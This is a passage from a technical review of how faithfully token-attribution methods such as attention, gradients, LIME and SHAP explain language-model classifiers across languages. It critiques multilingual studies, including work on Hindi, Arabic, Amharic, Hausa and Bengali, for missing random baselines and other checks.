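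For Mistral, gradients have a higher win rate than attention in Turkish (71.5% against 57.2%) but a much lower one in Arabic (39.9% against 72.6%). Basu and Chakraborty offer two possible explanations, neither of them convincing. They suggest that Turkish word structure may favour gradients, but the highest Turkish win rate in their results belongs to attention, in Qwen. They also suggest that Arabic's right-to-left script may create difficulties for attributions that depend on position, but a model receives Arabic tokens in reading order, regardless of how a screen displays them.

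### Explanations worse than random

Without a random baseline, an attribution that picks the wrong words looks like one with a modest score. Basu and Chakraborty found win rates below 50% in almost a third of their English deletion tests. Attention fell below 50% in only four of 28 combinations of model and dataset, so most of the low win rates must come from gradients. In the other six languages, attention fell below 50% in 12 of 41 combinations. Five of these were within 2 points of chance, and the seven clear cases were in French, German, Hindi, Turkish and Arabic.

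In an English review that called a film "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient rationale for Llama 3.1 consisted of the word "a" and ignored all three adjectives. It did worse than every set of randomly chosen words. The same happened with "fast, funny, enjoyable". If a method consistently prefers the first short function word, the error is systematic, and averaging over more examples won't remove it. Because these examples are in English, translation and a lack of training data don't explain the error either.

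### The intervention can decide the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test with a second intervention, retrieval infill, which replaces a token with one from another example instead of deleting it. The text keeps its length and contains only ordinary tokens, so it should be a less unnatural input for the model. But the new token may carry the same information as the old one. If "never" replaces "not" in the toy sentence, the model's confidence may hardly change, and "not" will appear unimportant.

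| Attention in | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, English inference | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1, Arabic | 63.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1, Chinese | 49.1 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek, German | 43.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT-2, Turkish | 29.7 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1, French | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen, Turkish | 79.3 | 81.6 |

For Llama 3.1 in Chinese, attention tests as no better than chance when tokens are deleted and clearly worse than chance when they are replaced. In Arabic, the verdict for the same model changes from "faithful" to "anti-faithful". Across the 39 combinations in the six languages for which both results exist, the average change is about 7 points, and nine combinations cross the 55% line between near-random and weakly faithful, compared with five of 28 in English. Chinese has the least stable verdicts of the six languages, with four of six changing, even though its win rates under deletion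 were the most uniform.

There is no correct explanation to check against, so nobody knows whether deletion or replacement gives the right answer. Their agreement still has some value because they have different faults. Deletion breaks the text, and replacement can reintroduce information, so the close results of 80.8% and 81.8% are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Masking is a standard choice for BERT but fails in generative models. On 100 English reviews, attention in GPT-2 beat random word choice in 59.8% of comparisons when words were deleted, but in only 12.9% and 13.4% when they were replaced with two kinds of placeholder token. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the drop to degenerate outputs, because generative models have not learned to process such placeholders. If the placeholders lead to nearly the same output whichever tokens they replace, ties become common, and counting ties as losses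 would be enough to pull the win rate far below 50%, even if attention picks good words.

The ranking of methods also depends on the length of the rationale. For GPT-2 in German, attention rises from 47.2% to 66.6% as the rationale grows from 10% to 50% of the tokens, while gradients fall from 54.5% to 42.0%.

The size of the unit removed can reverse a result. In a preliminary experiment on 50 English maths problems, Basu and Chakraborty removed either tokens or whole reasoning steps from the text a model had written. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the necessity score of the removed parts was 0.13 with tokens and 0.80 with steps. Nobody has repeated this comparison in the six other languages, where the choice between word pieces and whole words raises the same problem.

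### Does heavier splitting lower faithfulness?

Zhao and Aletras found strong negative correlations between extra splitting and faithfulness, −0.91 for comprehensiveness and −0.86 for sufficiency. If splitting had such a strong effect everywhere, generative models should have low win rates in the languages they split most.

Basu and Chakraborty report how many tokens per character each tokenizer produces, relative to English. The table lists these ratios beside the win rates for attention under deletion.

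| Model | French | German | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.8× / 15.8% | 2.0× / 49.1% | 8.1× / 65.4% | 10.7× / 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.3× / 80.8% | 1.4× / 39.1% | 2.5× / 44.6% | 4.2× / 49.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.3× / 44.9% | 1.4× / 49.0% | 2.5× / 53.7% | 4.2× / 58.3% |
| Mistral | 1.4× / 53.5% | 1.5× / 65.6% | 5.0× / 53.1% | 5.7× / 60.2% |

GPT-2 does best in Hindi, which it splits into more than eight times as many tokens per character as English. Llama 3.1 splits French and German about equally but wins twice as often in French. Over all 16 cells, the correlation is about +0.26, and it is still +0.21 without GPT-2's French result, which is doubtful for reasons given below. These results don't show the strong negative relationship, but with so few models they aren't evidence that splitting helps.

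The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Zhao and Aletras divide each score by the random baseline. In the example of the ten-word review, splitting the decisive word into three pieces lowered that ratio from 10 to 4. A win rate that counts ties as half would fall only from 95% to 87.5%, because the rationale would tie with 3 of the 12 single tokens instead of 1 of 10. Win rates would therefore show little of this effect of splitting.

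Tokens per character is also a poor way to compare how finely a tokenizer splits text in different scripts. A Chinese character often carries as much meaning as several English letters, so a ratio of 10.7 doesn't mean that a Chinese review needs 10.7 times as many tokens as its English translation.

The tokenizer swap in French is the only experiment that changed the tokenizer directly. It showed an effect on deletion scores, but it covered only one language and one pair of classifiers. The ICE data cover more languages, but they come from existing models that also differ in other ways. Tokenization probably affects these scores, but token counts alone aren't enough to predict whether an attribution in Hindi will be faithful.

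GPT-2's result in Hindi also shows that a method can have a good win rate without giving a useful explanation. An English GPT-2 token covers roughly four characters, so a ratio of 8.1 means about two tokens for every Hindi character. The test therefore deletes fragments of characters, and a heat map over these fragments would be unreadable even if every score were right.

### Unstable numbers, and models that may not understand the text

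The study's most striking figure, a 15.8% win rate for attention in GPT-2 on French (confidence interval 11.2% to 20.4%), is also its least secure. It comes from the main results, but a separate analysis of rationale length gives 49.0% for the same model, method and language when rationales contain 20% of the tokens, and between 47.6% and 49.0% across all lengths tested. Gradients show the same discrepancy, with 14.8% in the main results and 49.6% in the length analysis. The other attention results that appear in both analyses, for GPT-2 in German and for LFM2 in both languages, differ by only about 4 points.

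The interval rules out ordinary sampling error, so something else must differ between the two runs, perhaps the prompt or the selection of reviews. If 49.0% replaced 15.8%, the French average would rise from 54.9% to 59.7%, and the lowest attention win rate under deletion would be 29.7%, for GPT-2 in Turkish. Results would still vary widely between models, but they would no longer support the claim that attributions for GPT-2 in French are far worse than random.

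Prompt wording can cause changes of this size. Across five wordings of the same English sentiment question, the win rate for attention in GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. The rate for gradients ranged from 46.3% to 64.6%, and the better method depended on the wording. On e-SNLI, the gradient win rate ranged from 14.7% to 68.6%. A 20-point difference between two languages therefore means little if the prompt for one happened to suit the model better.

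On e-SNLI, GPT-2 was right in only 31% to 34% of cases, while guessing among the three labels would give 33%. Yet with one prompt, attention won 95.5% of comparisons, more than in any other prompt test. The explanation may well have been faithful to a process that had nothing to do with inference. The same could be true in other languages. GPT-2 learned mostly from English text, so it probably can't judge the sentiment of a Hindi review. The multilingual win rates are reported without accuracies, so a high rate could mean that an attribution explains either a competent decision or a guess.

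For DeepSeek, the choice of test can determine whether there is a result at all. It produced no valid output in Arabic under deletion, which Basu and Chakraborty attribute to the model, but under replacement it had the highest Arabic win rate of all, at 80.0%. In Hindi and Chinese, the replacement test failed because of the tokenizer.

Based on their results, Basu and Chakraborty recommend, for example, attention in Qwen for German and GPT-2 for Hindi. Each recommendation is the best of up to 14 combinations of model and method, so some probably won by chance. An analyst also has to explain the model that made the decision, so GPT-2's high win rate in Hindi doesn't help someone whose classifier runs on Llama 3.1, where attention's win rate is 44.6%.

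### No link to agreement with people

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether rationales that overlap more with human ones are more faithful. On e-SNLI, the correlation between overlap and faithfulness was between −0.018 and +0.033 for attention and gradients in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. Each test used at least 351 examples, enough to rule out a correlation much above 0.1. They conclude that faithfulness and plausibility are unrelated and need separate tests.

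This result is unsurprising for GPT-2. People marked the words that justify the correct label, and there is no reason to expect a model that performs no better than guessing to use those words. The null result is more informative if the other two models can do the task, but it still covers only one English dataset. It does not show that the two qualities are unrelated in Hindi or Turkish, though it gives no reason to assume that a sensible-looking rationale in those languages is faithful.

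### Evidence that the model cites itself

In another test of generative models, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, used machine translations of three English datasets into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to give a label, copy the words that served as evidence, and write an explanation. The copied words are not attribution scores, since the model chooses them itself, but they can be tested in the same way. Here, comprehensiveness is the share of predictions that change when the cited words are masked, and sufficiency is the share that stay the same when everything else is masked.

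The experiment varied only the language of the explanation. When the models wrote their explanations in English instead of the input language, comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations of model, language and task. The largest relative drop in comprehensiveness was in Hindi fact-checking with Qwen, from 0.579 to 0.101. Accuracy changed by less than 0.01. Banerjee and colleagues infer that asking for English makes the models cite words that read like a good summary but the prediction doesn't depend on.

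There is no random baseline, so the results are equally consistent with the request for English making predictions more stable when words are missing. Suppose that masking *any* words changes 70% of predictions in the other condition and 45% in the condition that requests English. Comprehensiveness would then fall from 0.70 to 0.45 and sufficiency would rise from 0.30 to 0.55, whichever words the model cited. Comparing the cited words with random words of equal length in both conditions would show which explanation is correct.

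The same ambiguity affects comparisons between languages. When the input and explanation are in the same language, comprehensiveness is higher than in English in 18 of 24 cases. This could be because the explanations identify better evidence or because the predictions change more easily. Prompt wording seems to matter less here than it did for GPT-2. For Qwen on Hindi inference, five paraphrases of the prompt gave a standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with a drop of 0.258.

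The amount of text that remains can also distort soft sufficiency scores. A method that assigns 0.5 to every token keeps half the input, while one whose scores for 30 tokens add up to 1 keeps about 3%. The first method could score higher without identifying any important words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a newer proposal for generative models, controls for the amount retained, as its title indicates. Win rates also control for it, at least in tokens, because every random set is the same size as the rationale.

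These tests thus include two South Asian languages, Hindi and Bengali. The effect of English explanations was least often statistically significant in Bengali, the lowest-resource language that Banerjee and colleagues included. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate-speech benchmark, also includes Hindi, but its comparison is with human rationales. For Amharic and Hausa, researchers have computed token attributions with encoder-only sentiment classifiers and used generative models only to predict the label. Measuring a generative model's win rate in either language would take little more than a few hundred labelled texts and a model shown to be able to classify them.

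## Comparisons with the words people mark as important

Plausibility tests compare attribution scores with the words that people marked as important. They don't change the input, so they avoid the broken sentences that deletion tests create.

### Average precision on a five-word sentence

Suppose people mark "not" and "good" in "The film was not good", and an attribution method ranks the words "not", "film", "good", "the", "was". To compute average precision, one goes down the ranking and notes, at each marked word, what share of the words so far people had marked. That share is 1/1 at "not" and 2/3 at "good". With $R$ marked words and a share of $P_j$ at the $j$-th of them,

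$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} P_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{3}\right) = 0.83$$

Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision scores for all sentences. A perfect ranking always scores 1, but the score of a random ranking depends on how many words the sentence has and how many of them people marked.

| Marked words | Words in the sentence | Average score of a random ranking |
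|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.53 |

If people mark two words in a five-word English sentence and two in its ten-word translation, the score expected by chance falls from 0.59 to 0.37. Even cutting every English word in half, so that people mark the same share of the text but four of ten units, lowers it to 0.53. A lower score in another language can therefore come from the way its text divides into units.

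On e-SNLI, an English inference dataset with human highlights, Zaman and Belinkov found a mean average precision of 0.653 for saliency (the absolute gradient) and 0.651 for input times gradient with the norm. Leaving one word out scored 0.547, Shapley sampling 0.522 and LIME 0.407. Embedding values alone had nearly matched the best method on the translation-based measure but scored only 0.437 on e-SNLI. They still beat LIME, even though they carry no information about the model's decision. Zaman and Belinkov give no score for random rankings, so it is unclear how far any of these methods exceeds chance.

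### Film reviews in English, Danish and Italian

To compare languages, Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022) machine-translated 250 sentences from English film reviews into Danish and Italian for *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?*, then corrected the translations by hand. About one sentence in six needed correcting. For example, the program translated "plot holes" into Danish as *parcelhuller*, which means holes in plots of land.

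Four volunteers with linguistic training annotated the sentences, two for each language, so at least one must have worked in more than one language. They marked the passages that supported the sentiment label and ranked up to five single words. As a check, nine other people guessed the sentiment of 28 examples. They were right 82% of the time when they saw the highlights and 70% when they saw only the plain text.

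The study trained mBERT and XLM-R on English, Danish, Italian or all three, and explained their predictions with SHAP and LIME. It used two measures of agreement:

- *Passage agreement* is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, and 50% is chance level. In the five-word example, this holds for five of the six possible pairs, or 83%.
- *Rank agreement* compares the two lists of top words from the top down, with about 86% of the weight on the first three ranks. It runs from 0 for lists with no words in common to 100% for identical ones.

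| | English | Italian | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| SHAP, passages | 68.9 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| LIME, passages | 66.2 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| SHAP, ranks | 50.9 | 49.0 | 48.5 |
| LIME, ranks | 52.0 | 51.7 | 49.6 |
| Mean of the four scores | 59.5 | 59.3 | 57.5 |

Danish comes last in every row of scores, and Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that multilingual models are not equally right for the right reasons across languages. Disagreement between annotators is an unlikely cause, because the Italian annotators agreed less than the Danish ones did. But the gap between English and Danish is only 2 points, and it is larger for mBERT (3.1 points) than for XLM-R (0.8). mBERT was also the weaker classifier in Danish, with an average accuracy of 74% against 82% for XLM-R. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from mBERT's trouble with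 Danish rather than from a general failure of SHAP or LIME in that language. The training sentences were also uncorrected machine translations. (A table caption in the paper gives mBERT the better agreement with people, but the figures below it favour XLM-R in 40 of 48 comparisons.)

Jørgensen and colleagues report correlations of at most 0.15 between accuracy and agreement with people, and suggest that models can reach the right label by several strategies. They probably calculated these correlations across single sentences. Across the averages for the 24 combinations of model, training language and test language, the correlations are much higher, from 0.35 for SHAP's passages to 0.81 for LIME's ranks. Still, training XLM-R on all three languages instead of English alone barely changed its accuracy on English (85.4% to 85.8%) but lowered LIME's rank agreement from 56.9 to 48.7.

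The instructions to annotators also affect the comparison. In "A deep and meaningful film", a person marks "deep and meaningful" as one passage, which includes "and" only because of its position. In the study's example, "and" has the highest score of any English word, 2.70, while the Danish *og* scores 0.67. The passage measure counts this high score in the English attribution's favor, even though "and" does not indicate whether the reviewer liked the film.

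The agreement is also modest in absolute terms. Jørgensen and colleagues fitted a formula that used a word's score to predict whether people had marked it, and tested it on 50 new sentences. The formula was right for 69% to 75% of words, depending on the language, model and method. Predicting that people marked no words would have been right for about 68%.

### Highlights copied from English

Zaman and Belinkov built e-XNLI, a multilingual dataset of highlights, by running saliency with mBERT on the English sentences and keeping every word that scored above a threshold. They chose the threshold to fit the human highlights in e-SNLI. A word aligner then copied the highlights to the translations in 14 languages. To check the result, they computed the mean average precision of saliency in each language against the copied highlights. The table lists these scores beside mBERT's accuracy.

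| Language | Accuracy | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.75 | 0.766 |
| French | 0.74 | 0.739 |
| German | 0.71 | 0.732 |
| Vietnamese | 0.70 | 0.572 |
| Bulgarian | 0.70 | 0.701 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.543 |
| Russian | 0.69 | 0.686 |
| Greek | 0.67 | 0.696 |
| Arabic | 0.66 | 0.663 |
| Turkish | 0.63 | 0.665 |
| Hindi | 0.61 | 0.604 |
| Urdu | 0.59 | 0.575 |
| Thai | 0.55 | 0.932 |
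| Swahili | 0.51 | 0.580 |

The score for English is exactly 1 because the English highlights are the words with the top saliency scores. In the other languages, the test measures whether saliency gives top scores to the translations of those words. This is the translation-based measure with a threshold added, and it involves no human judgement about the sentence being scored.

Suppose the model has learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Given "The shop is open" and "The shop is not busy", it wrongly predicts that the sentences contradict each other. Saliency highlights "not" in English, the aligner marks *nicht* in the German translation, and saliency ranks *nicht* first there as well. Saliency therefore scores 1, although a person would focus on "open" and "busy" and see that a shop can be open without being busy. A method that ranked those two words first would score worse.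 The dataset is unsuitable for comparing attribution methods because it favours saliency, which was used to create it.

The way text is split into words may also distort the scores of the 14 languages. Their rank correlation with accuracy is about 0.30, but it rises to about 0.97 without Thai, Chinese and Vietnamese. Dropping outliers after looking at the data exaggerates any correlation, but these are also the three languages in which spaces don't separate words (Vietnamese uses them between syllables). If the software split Thai only at spaces, each unit would be a whole phrase, most phrases would contain a highlight, and any ranking would score close to 1. Splitting Chinese into characters and Vietnamese into syllables would lower their scores, because smaller units lower the chance level. All three languages deviate in the expected direction. This explanation is a conjecture that Zaman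 and Belinkov don't discuss, but it would explain why Thai has the best score here and the worst on their translation-based measure.

They also asked people to correct the machine's highlights for 30 examples in each of four languages. Precision is the share of the machine's highlights the person kept, and recall is the share of the person's highlights the machine had found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

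| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| English | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Arabic | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

This check involves human judgement, but it is lenient. The annotators, Zaman, Belinkov and a colleague, edited the machine's highlights instead of marking clean sentences, so they probably left in some words they would not have chosen. They also ignored examples that the model had classified wrongly, where highlights are most likely to look odd. Russian scored above English, although its highlights were copied from the English ones and copying could hardly have improved them. This suggests that the differences between annotators are at least as large as those between languages. Zaman and Belinkov themselves advise caution in using the dataset.

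### Reading times

Eye-tracking can measure word importance without asking people to mark words. Researchers record how long people look at each word and compare these times with attribution scores. For English, Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021) found that gradients matched reading times better than attention did. *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance* (Morger, Brandl and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to Dutch, German and Russian, using mBERT and a single-language BERT for each language.

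With the best methods, the rank correlation between scores and reading times was about 0.8 in German and 0.5 in Russian and Dutch. In English, it was about 0.5 for readers of a novel, close to the result for Dutch readers of the same novel, but clearly different for readers of film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. The German texts were passages from biology and physics textbooks. Morger and colleagues conclude that the differences depend more on the text collection than on the language. Last-layer attention, which is often used for explanations, correlated less strongly with reading times than gradients or first-layer attention did.

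Word length may account for much of this. People look longer at long words, and the number of letters in a word correlated with reading times at 0.85 in German and 0.61 in Russian, at least as strongly as the models' scores did. Morger and colleagues also summed the scores of a word's pieces, which favours long words when no score can be negative.

A regression over all words suggests that the models add some information beyond word length. For Dutch, word length alone explained 15% of the variation in reading times, and word length together with first-layer attention explained 64%. But the regression used each word's share of its sentence's total reading time. These shares and the attention weights are both larger in short sentences, because both must add up to 1. The Dutch sentences ranged from 1 to 60 words, so sentence length could account for part of the improvement.

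Reading times also differ between people. *Every word counts* (Brandl and Hollenstein, 2022) compared readers of 13 languages with model attention and found that the match varied considerably between languages. It also depended on how many words a reader skipped, how long they took and how large their vocabulary was. A person reading a novel isn't deciding on a label, so the words that take longest to read need not be the ones that would justify a classification. Morger and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison measures how well a method imitates human behaviour, not its faithfulness.

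### Amharic, Hausa and hate speech

Yimam, Belay and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on low-resource languages in *SAINT*. They collected about 1,500 to 1,900 online posts and comments in each of Amharic, Hausa, German and English. One trained annotator per language marked the positive and negative passages. The researchers then computed integrated gradients for six classifiers from the BERT and RoBERTa families, summed the scores of each word's pieces, and compared the signs of the word scores with the marked passages.

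| Language | Lowest F1 of the six models | Highest F1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 10.0 | 23.5 | 17.9 |
| Amharic | 8.2 | 23.3 | 15.5 |
| Hausa | 10.7 | 16.6 | 14.3 |
| English | 6.1 | 13.2 | 8.4 |

F1 is out of 100, so agreement is poor everywhere. English has the lowest score for all six models, the opposite of what we would expect if attributions were worse for languages with fewer resources. But the English posts came from debates about vaccination, while the Amharic and Hausa posts covered politics, religion and culture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

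Much of the poor agreement may come from the threshold. Yimam and colleagues set it to zero, which would make nearly every word count as either positive or negative, but people mark only some of the words. If people mark 10% of the words and an attribution labels all of them, its F1 cannot exceed 18, even if it has the right sign for every marked word. With random signs, its F1 would be about 9. Without a random baseline, we can't tell whether the scores in the table reflect any agreement beyond chance.

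One result suggests that they may not. The highest agreement with the Amharic annotator, 23.3, belongs to a German BERT, whose vocabulary probably contains few or no Amharic letters. When Yimam and colleagues trained that model on the Amharic posts, it scored 67.8 on sentiment, and two English models scored 67.7. All three would get such scores if they gave almost every post the most common label. XLM-R, which had Amharic in its training data, scored 87.6 on sentiment but agreed less with the annotator (16.1).

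Yimam and colleagues list several causes of low agreement, including wrong predictions, small training sets, and attribution scores with opposite signs within a passage that the annotator marked as a whole. They also asked generative models to tag the words directly. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini reached an F1 of 43.9 in Amharic and 37.1 in Hausa, far above the scores for integrated gradients. But they asked for the same kind of tags that the annotators had produced, so these scores measure how well the model imitates an annotator, not which words determined the model's own label.

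Newer work on generative models mostly tests words that the models choose themselves. *MFTCXplain* (2025) provides human rationales for hate speech in English, Italian, Portuguese and Persian, and reports that their agreement with the models' rationales varies widely with language and prompt. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) found that models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3 classify sentiment in Danish and Italian about as well as in English. So mBERT's weakness in Danish is partly due to its age, but good classification in a language doesn't guarantee plausible attributions.

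### Finding the cause of low agreement

Low agreement can mean that the explanation is wrong, that the model relies on the wrong cues, or that the annotators would not have agreed with other speakers of the language. In the first case one should replace the attribution method, in the second the model, and in the third neither. Distinguishing these cases takes further comparisons because the agreement score is the same in all three.

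When attributions don't match the words people mark, comparing models on the same sentences with the same annotators can point to the model as the cause, as it did for Danish. The attribution method can be tested in the same way by comparing it with others, although two methods may share a fault. Checking the annotators requires at least two per language, because their agreement with each other sets a realistic ceiling on how closely attributions can match their choices. Yimam and colleagues had one annotator each for Amharic and Hausa, so they cannot estimate this ceiling, and they recommend adding three to five more.

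Two annotators with similar backgrounds may agree with each other but differ from other speakers. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) therefore collected rationales from six demographic groups, recruited by age and ethnicity, but only for English texts. Comparisons between languages usually involve different annotators too. Bilingual annotators could separate the effect of the language from that of the annotator by marking the important words in a Hausa sentence and, some weeks later, in its English translation. If they chose corresponding words both times but the attribution matched their choices only in English, their preferences could not explain the difference.

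High agreement between attributions and human rationales is also hard to interpret, since Basu and Chakraborty found no correlation between plausibility and faithfulness even in English. Human rationales are more useful for choosing what to test. If Amharic speakers consistently mark a word as important but the attribution ranks it last, an analyst can replace that word and see whether the label changes.

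## How explanations are used and displayed in low-resource settings

Researchers who build classifiers for languages such as Bengali, Urdu and Hausa often treat attribution methods as ready to use. They train a model, run LIME or SHAP on a few texts and present the scores as the reasons for the model's predictions. The papers discussed here, mostly from 2025 and 2026, are examples of this practice, but they aren't a systematic sample and can't show how common it is.

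Their preference for LIME and SHAP is typical. In interviews with 15 practitioners from industry and academia, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that eight used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient-based methods. But much of the multilingual evidence on faithfulness doesn't cover LIME or SHAP, so anyone who applies LIME to Bengali or Amharic relies mostly on evidence from English.

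### What researchers conclude from the scores

*A Unified BERT-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Simultaneous Headline Classification and Sentiment Analysis* (2025) applies LIME to a model that classifies Bengali news. The model gave one headline a probability of 0.53 for "politics" and 0.32 for "other", and the paper concludes from LIME's scores that the model identifies political terms. The model classified a second example as neutral, and the paper concludes from it that the model relies on context rather than isolated emotional words.

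LIME can't support the second conclusion, because its linear formula has no term for the combined effect of two words, such as "not" and "good" in the toy sentence. A neutral text may also contain no emotional words for the model to use. A better test would be to put the same emotional word into several contexts and check whether its effect changes.

How a reader interprets an explanation can depend on whether they know the language. *Investigating the Impact of Language-Adaptive Fine-Tuning on Sentiment Analysis in Hausa Language* (2025) presents an attention map in which AfriBERTa, a model trained on African languages, gives high weight to *Allah ya isa* in a negative text. The phrase literally means "God suffices", and people say it when someone has wronged them. A reader who knows no Hausa might suspect that the model treats religious language as negative, while a Hausa speaker would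 recognise a complaint. Either could be right about the model. The map alone can't settle the question, because attention weights don't show whether a word counts towards a positive or negative label, but classifying positive posts that also mention God would help. In a positive text, the map highlights *farin ciki* ("glad") and *da* ("that"). The paper takes this as evidence that the model captures positive sentiment, although *da* doesn't express any.

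LIME may have exposed a defect in a fake news classifier for Arabic, which has far more data than Hausa. *An algorithmic system for arabic fake news detection using neural networks* reports that words such as *Masr* ("Egypt"), *Aalanat* ("announced"), "December" and "2025" supported the label "real", which the model assigned with 93% to 99% confidence. The paper concludes that the model associates formal, official terminology with trustworthy reporting, though it notes that such tendencies depend on the dataset. But invented stories can contain dates too. If the scores are faithful, the classifier may have learned the publication dates of the genuine articles in its training data, much as the newsgroup classifier learned to rely on "Posting". Changing the year in the same articles would test this.

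The Arabic study also calls its explanations faithful because every text that LIME alters passes through the same language model and classifier as the original. Without this step, LIME would explain a different system. But even with it, LIME's linear approximation can fit the system poorly.

Other papers justify their explanations in general terms:

- *Cross-Dialect NER for Bangla Regional Dialects Using Leave-One-Dialect-Out Cross-Validation and Explainable AI* (2026) uses LIME with a model that finds names in Bengali dialects, and describes LIME as increasing trust in the predictions. A convincing but unfaithful explanation would increase trust too.
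- *An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* (2026) justifies SHAP by its effectiveness in other classification tasks.
- *BanglaSentNet* (2025), a Bengali sentiment system, describes attention as inherently interpretable, which researchers have disputed since 2019.
- *Explainable Amharic Emotional Text Classification Using Transfer Learning* sorts comments into seven emotions and reports the model's accuracy alongside its use of LIME. Accuracy doesn't show whether LIME explains the model correctly.

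Amharic also provides a case where a faithful explanation would be especially useful. According to a reviewer in PeerJ's *Review History*, one researcher had too few examples of sexually explicit Amharic text to train a classifier, so they adapted a hate-speech model and explained it with LIME. The adapted model might still react to hateful words that aren't sexual, and good attributions could reveal this.

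### Explaining a translation

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with QLoRA for Offensive Language Detection* (2025) covers posts that mix English with Roman Urdu (Urdu written in Latin letters). The researchers trained their models on English translations, ran LIME on those translations and mapped the influential words back to Roman Urdu. For example, *Tum bohat badtameez insaan ho* becomes "You are a very rude person", so a high score for "rude" would appear on *badtameez*.

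The classifier received an English translation of the Urdu post, not the word *badtameez* itself. The score might have been lower if the translation had used "naughty" instead, even though the Urdu post was the same. If the translation had left out the insult, the scores for the English words could not have revealed the omission. To explain the whole system, LIME would have to remove words from the Urdu post and translate each altered version again.

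The researchers applied SHAP only to RoBERTa and ModernBERT, citing its limitations with generative models, so the scores don't explain the generative models they fine-tuned. A Shapley calculation needs only a model's outputs, and Mohammadi carried one out for Qwen, so the obstacle is probably the software, not the method. The paper also reports that RoBERTa's highest scores went to "rude" and "dirty", but "dirty" doesn't appear in the example sentence.

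### Using attributions to create training data

Attributions can also help train models. *Explainable AI* uses them to generate extra Amharic training texts over several rounds, changing words with low attribution scores and keeping those with high scores. With XLM-R, this improved accuracy over the baseline by 6.6% on hate speech and 8.1% on sentiment. The method also outperformed existing ways of generating extra data by 4.8% and 5%, respectively.

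If the scores are wrong, the procedure can change the decisive word and leave a text with the wrong label, so the improvement suggests that the scores contain useful information about the task. Protecting randomly chosen words in the same procedure would show how much of the gain depends on the scores. Even a clear advantage over random words would only show that the protected words matter for the label, not that the model relied on them.

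### Which checks accompany the explanations

The table lists the checks that eight of these studies report. It includes *DeepHateExplainer* (2020), an older Bengali study. In a reader test, native speakers other than the researchers judged or used the explanations. A dash means the passages presenting the explanations mention no such check, though the paper may report one elsewhere.

| Paper | Language and task | Method | Faithfulness score | Random baseline | Reader test |
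|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepHateExplainer* | Bengali, hate speech | Sensitivity analysis, relevance propagation | Yes | No | – |
| *A Unified BERT-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Simultaneous Headline Classification and Sentiment Analysis* | Bengali, news topics and sentiment | LIME | – | – | – |
| *Cross-Dialect NER for Bangla Regional Dialects Using Leave-One-Dialect-Out Cross-Validation and Explainable AI* | Bengali dialects, names | LIME | – | – | – |
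| *An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* | Urdu, offensive content | SHAP | – | – | – |
| *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with QLoRA for Offensive Language Detection* | Roman Urdu and English, offensive language | LIME, SHAP | – | – | – |
| *Explainable Amharic Emotional Text Classification Using Transfer Learning* | Amharic, emotions | LIME | – | – | – |
| *Investigating the Impact of Language-Adaptive Fine-Tuning on Sentiment Analysis in Hausa Language* | Hausa, sentiment | Attention | – | – | – |
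| *An algorithmic system for arabic fake news detection using neural networks* | Arabic, fake news | LIME, SHAP | – | – | – |

Reader tests require speakers with time to take part, so a lack of resources can explain why they are rare. A random baseline needs only the trained model and texts the researchers already have, so its absence needs another explanation. In *BanHADEX*, a Bengali hate-speech dataset with human-written explanations, Raquib, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say that earlier Bengali work largely overlooked interpretability. In this sample, Bengali researchers did offer explanations, but mostly without evidence that the explanations were faithful.

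### A Bengali study that measured faithfulness

*DeepHateExplainer*, by Karim and colleagues, sorts Bengali texts into political, personal, geopolitical and religious hate. It combines several models, including a Bengali BERT, mBERT and XLM-R. It identifies important words with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes when the input changes, and layer-wise relevance propagation.

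Relevance propagation starts with the model's output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the basic version,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to $j$. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the first input gets 0.6 and the second 0.2. At the bottom of the network, the relevance of a word's embedding becomes the word's score.

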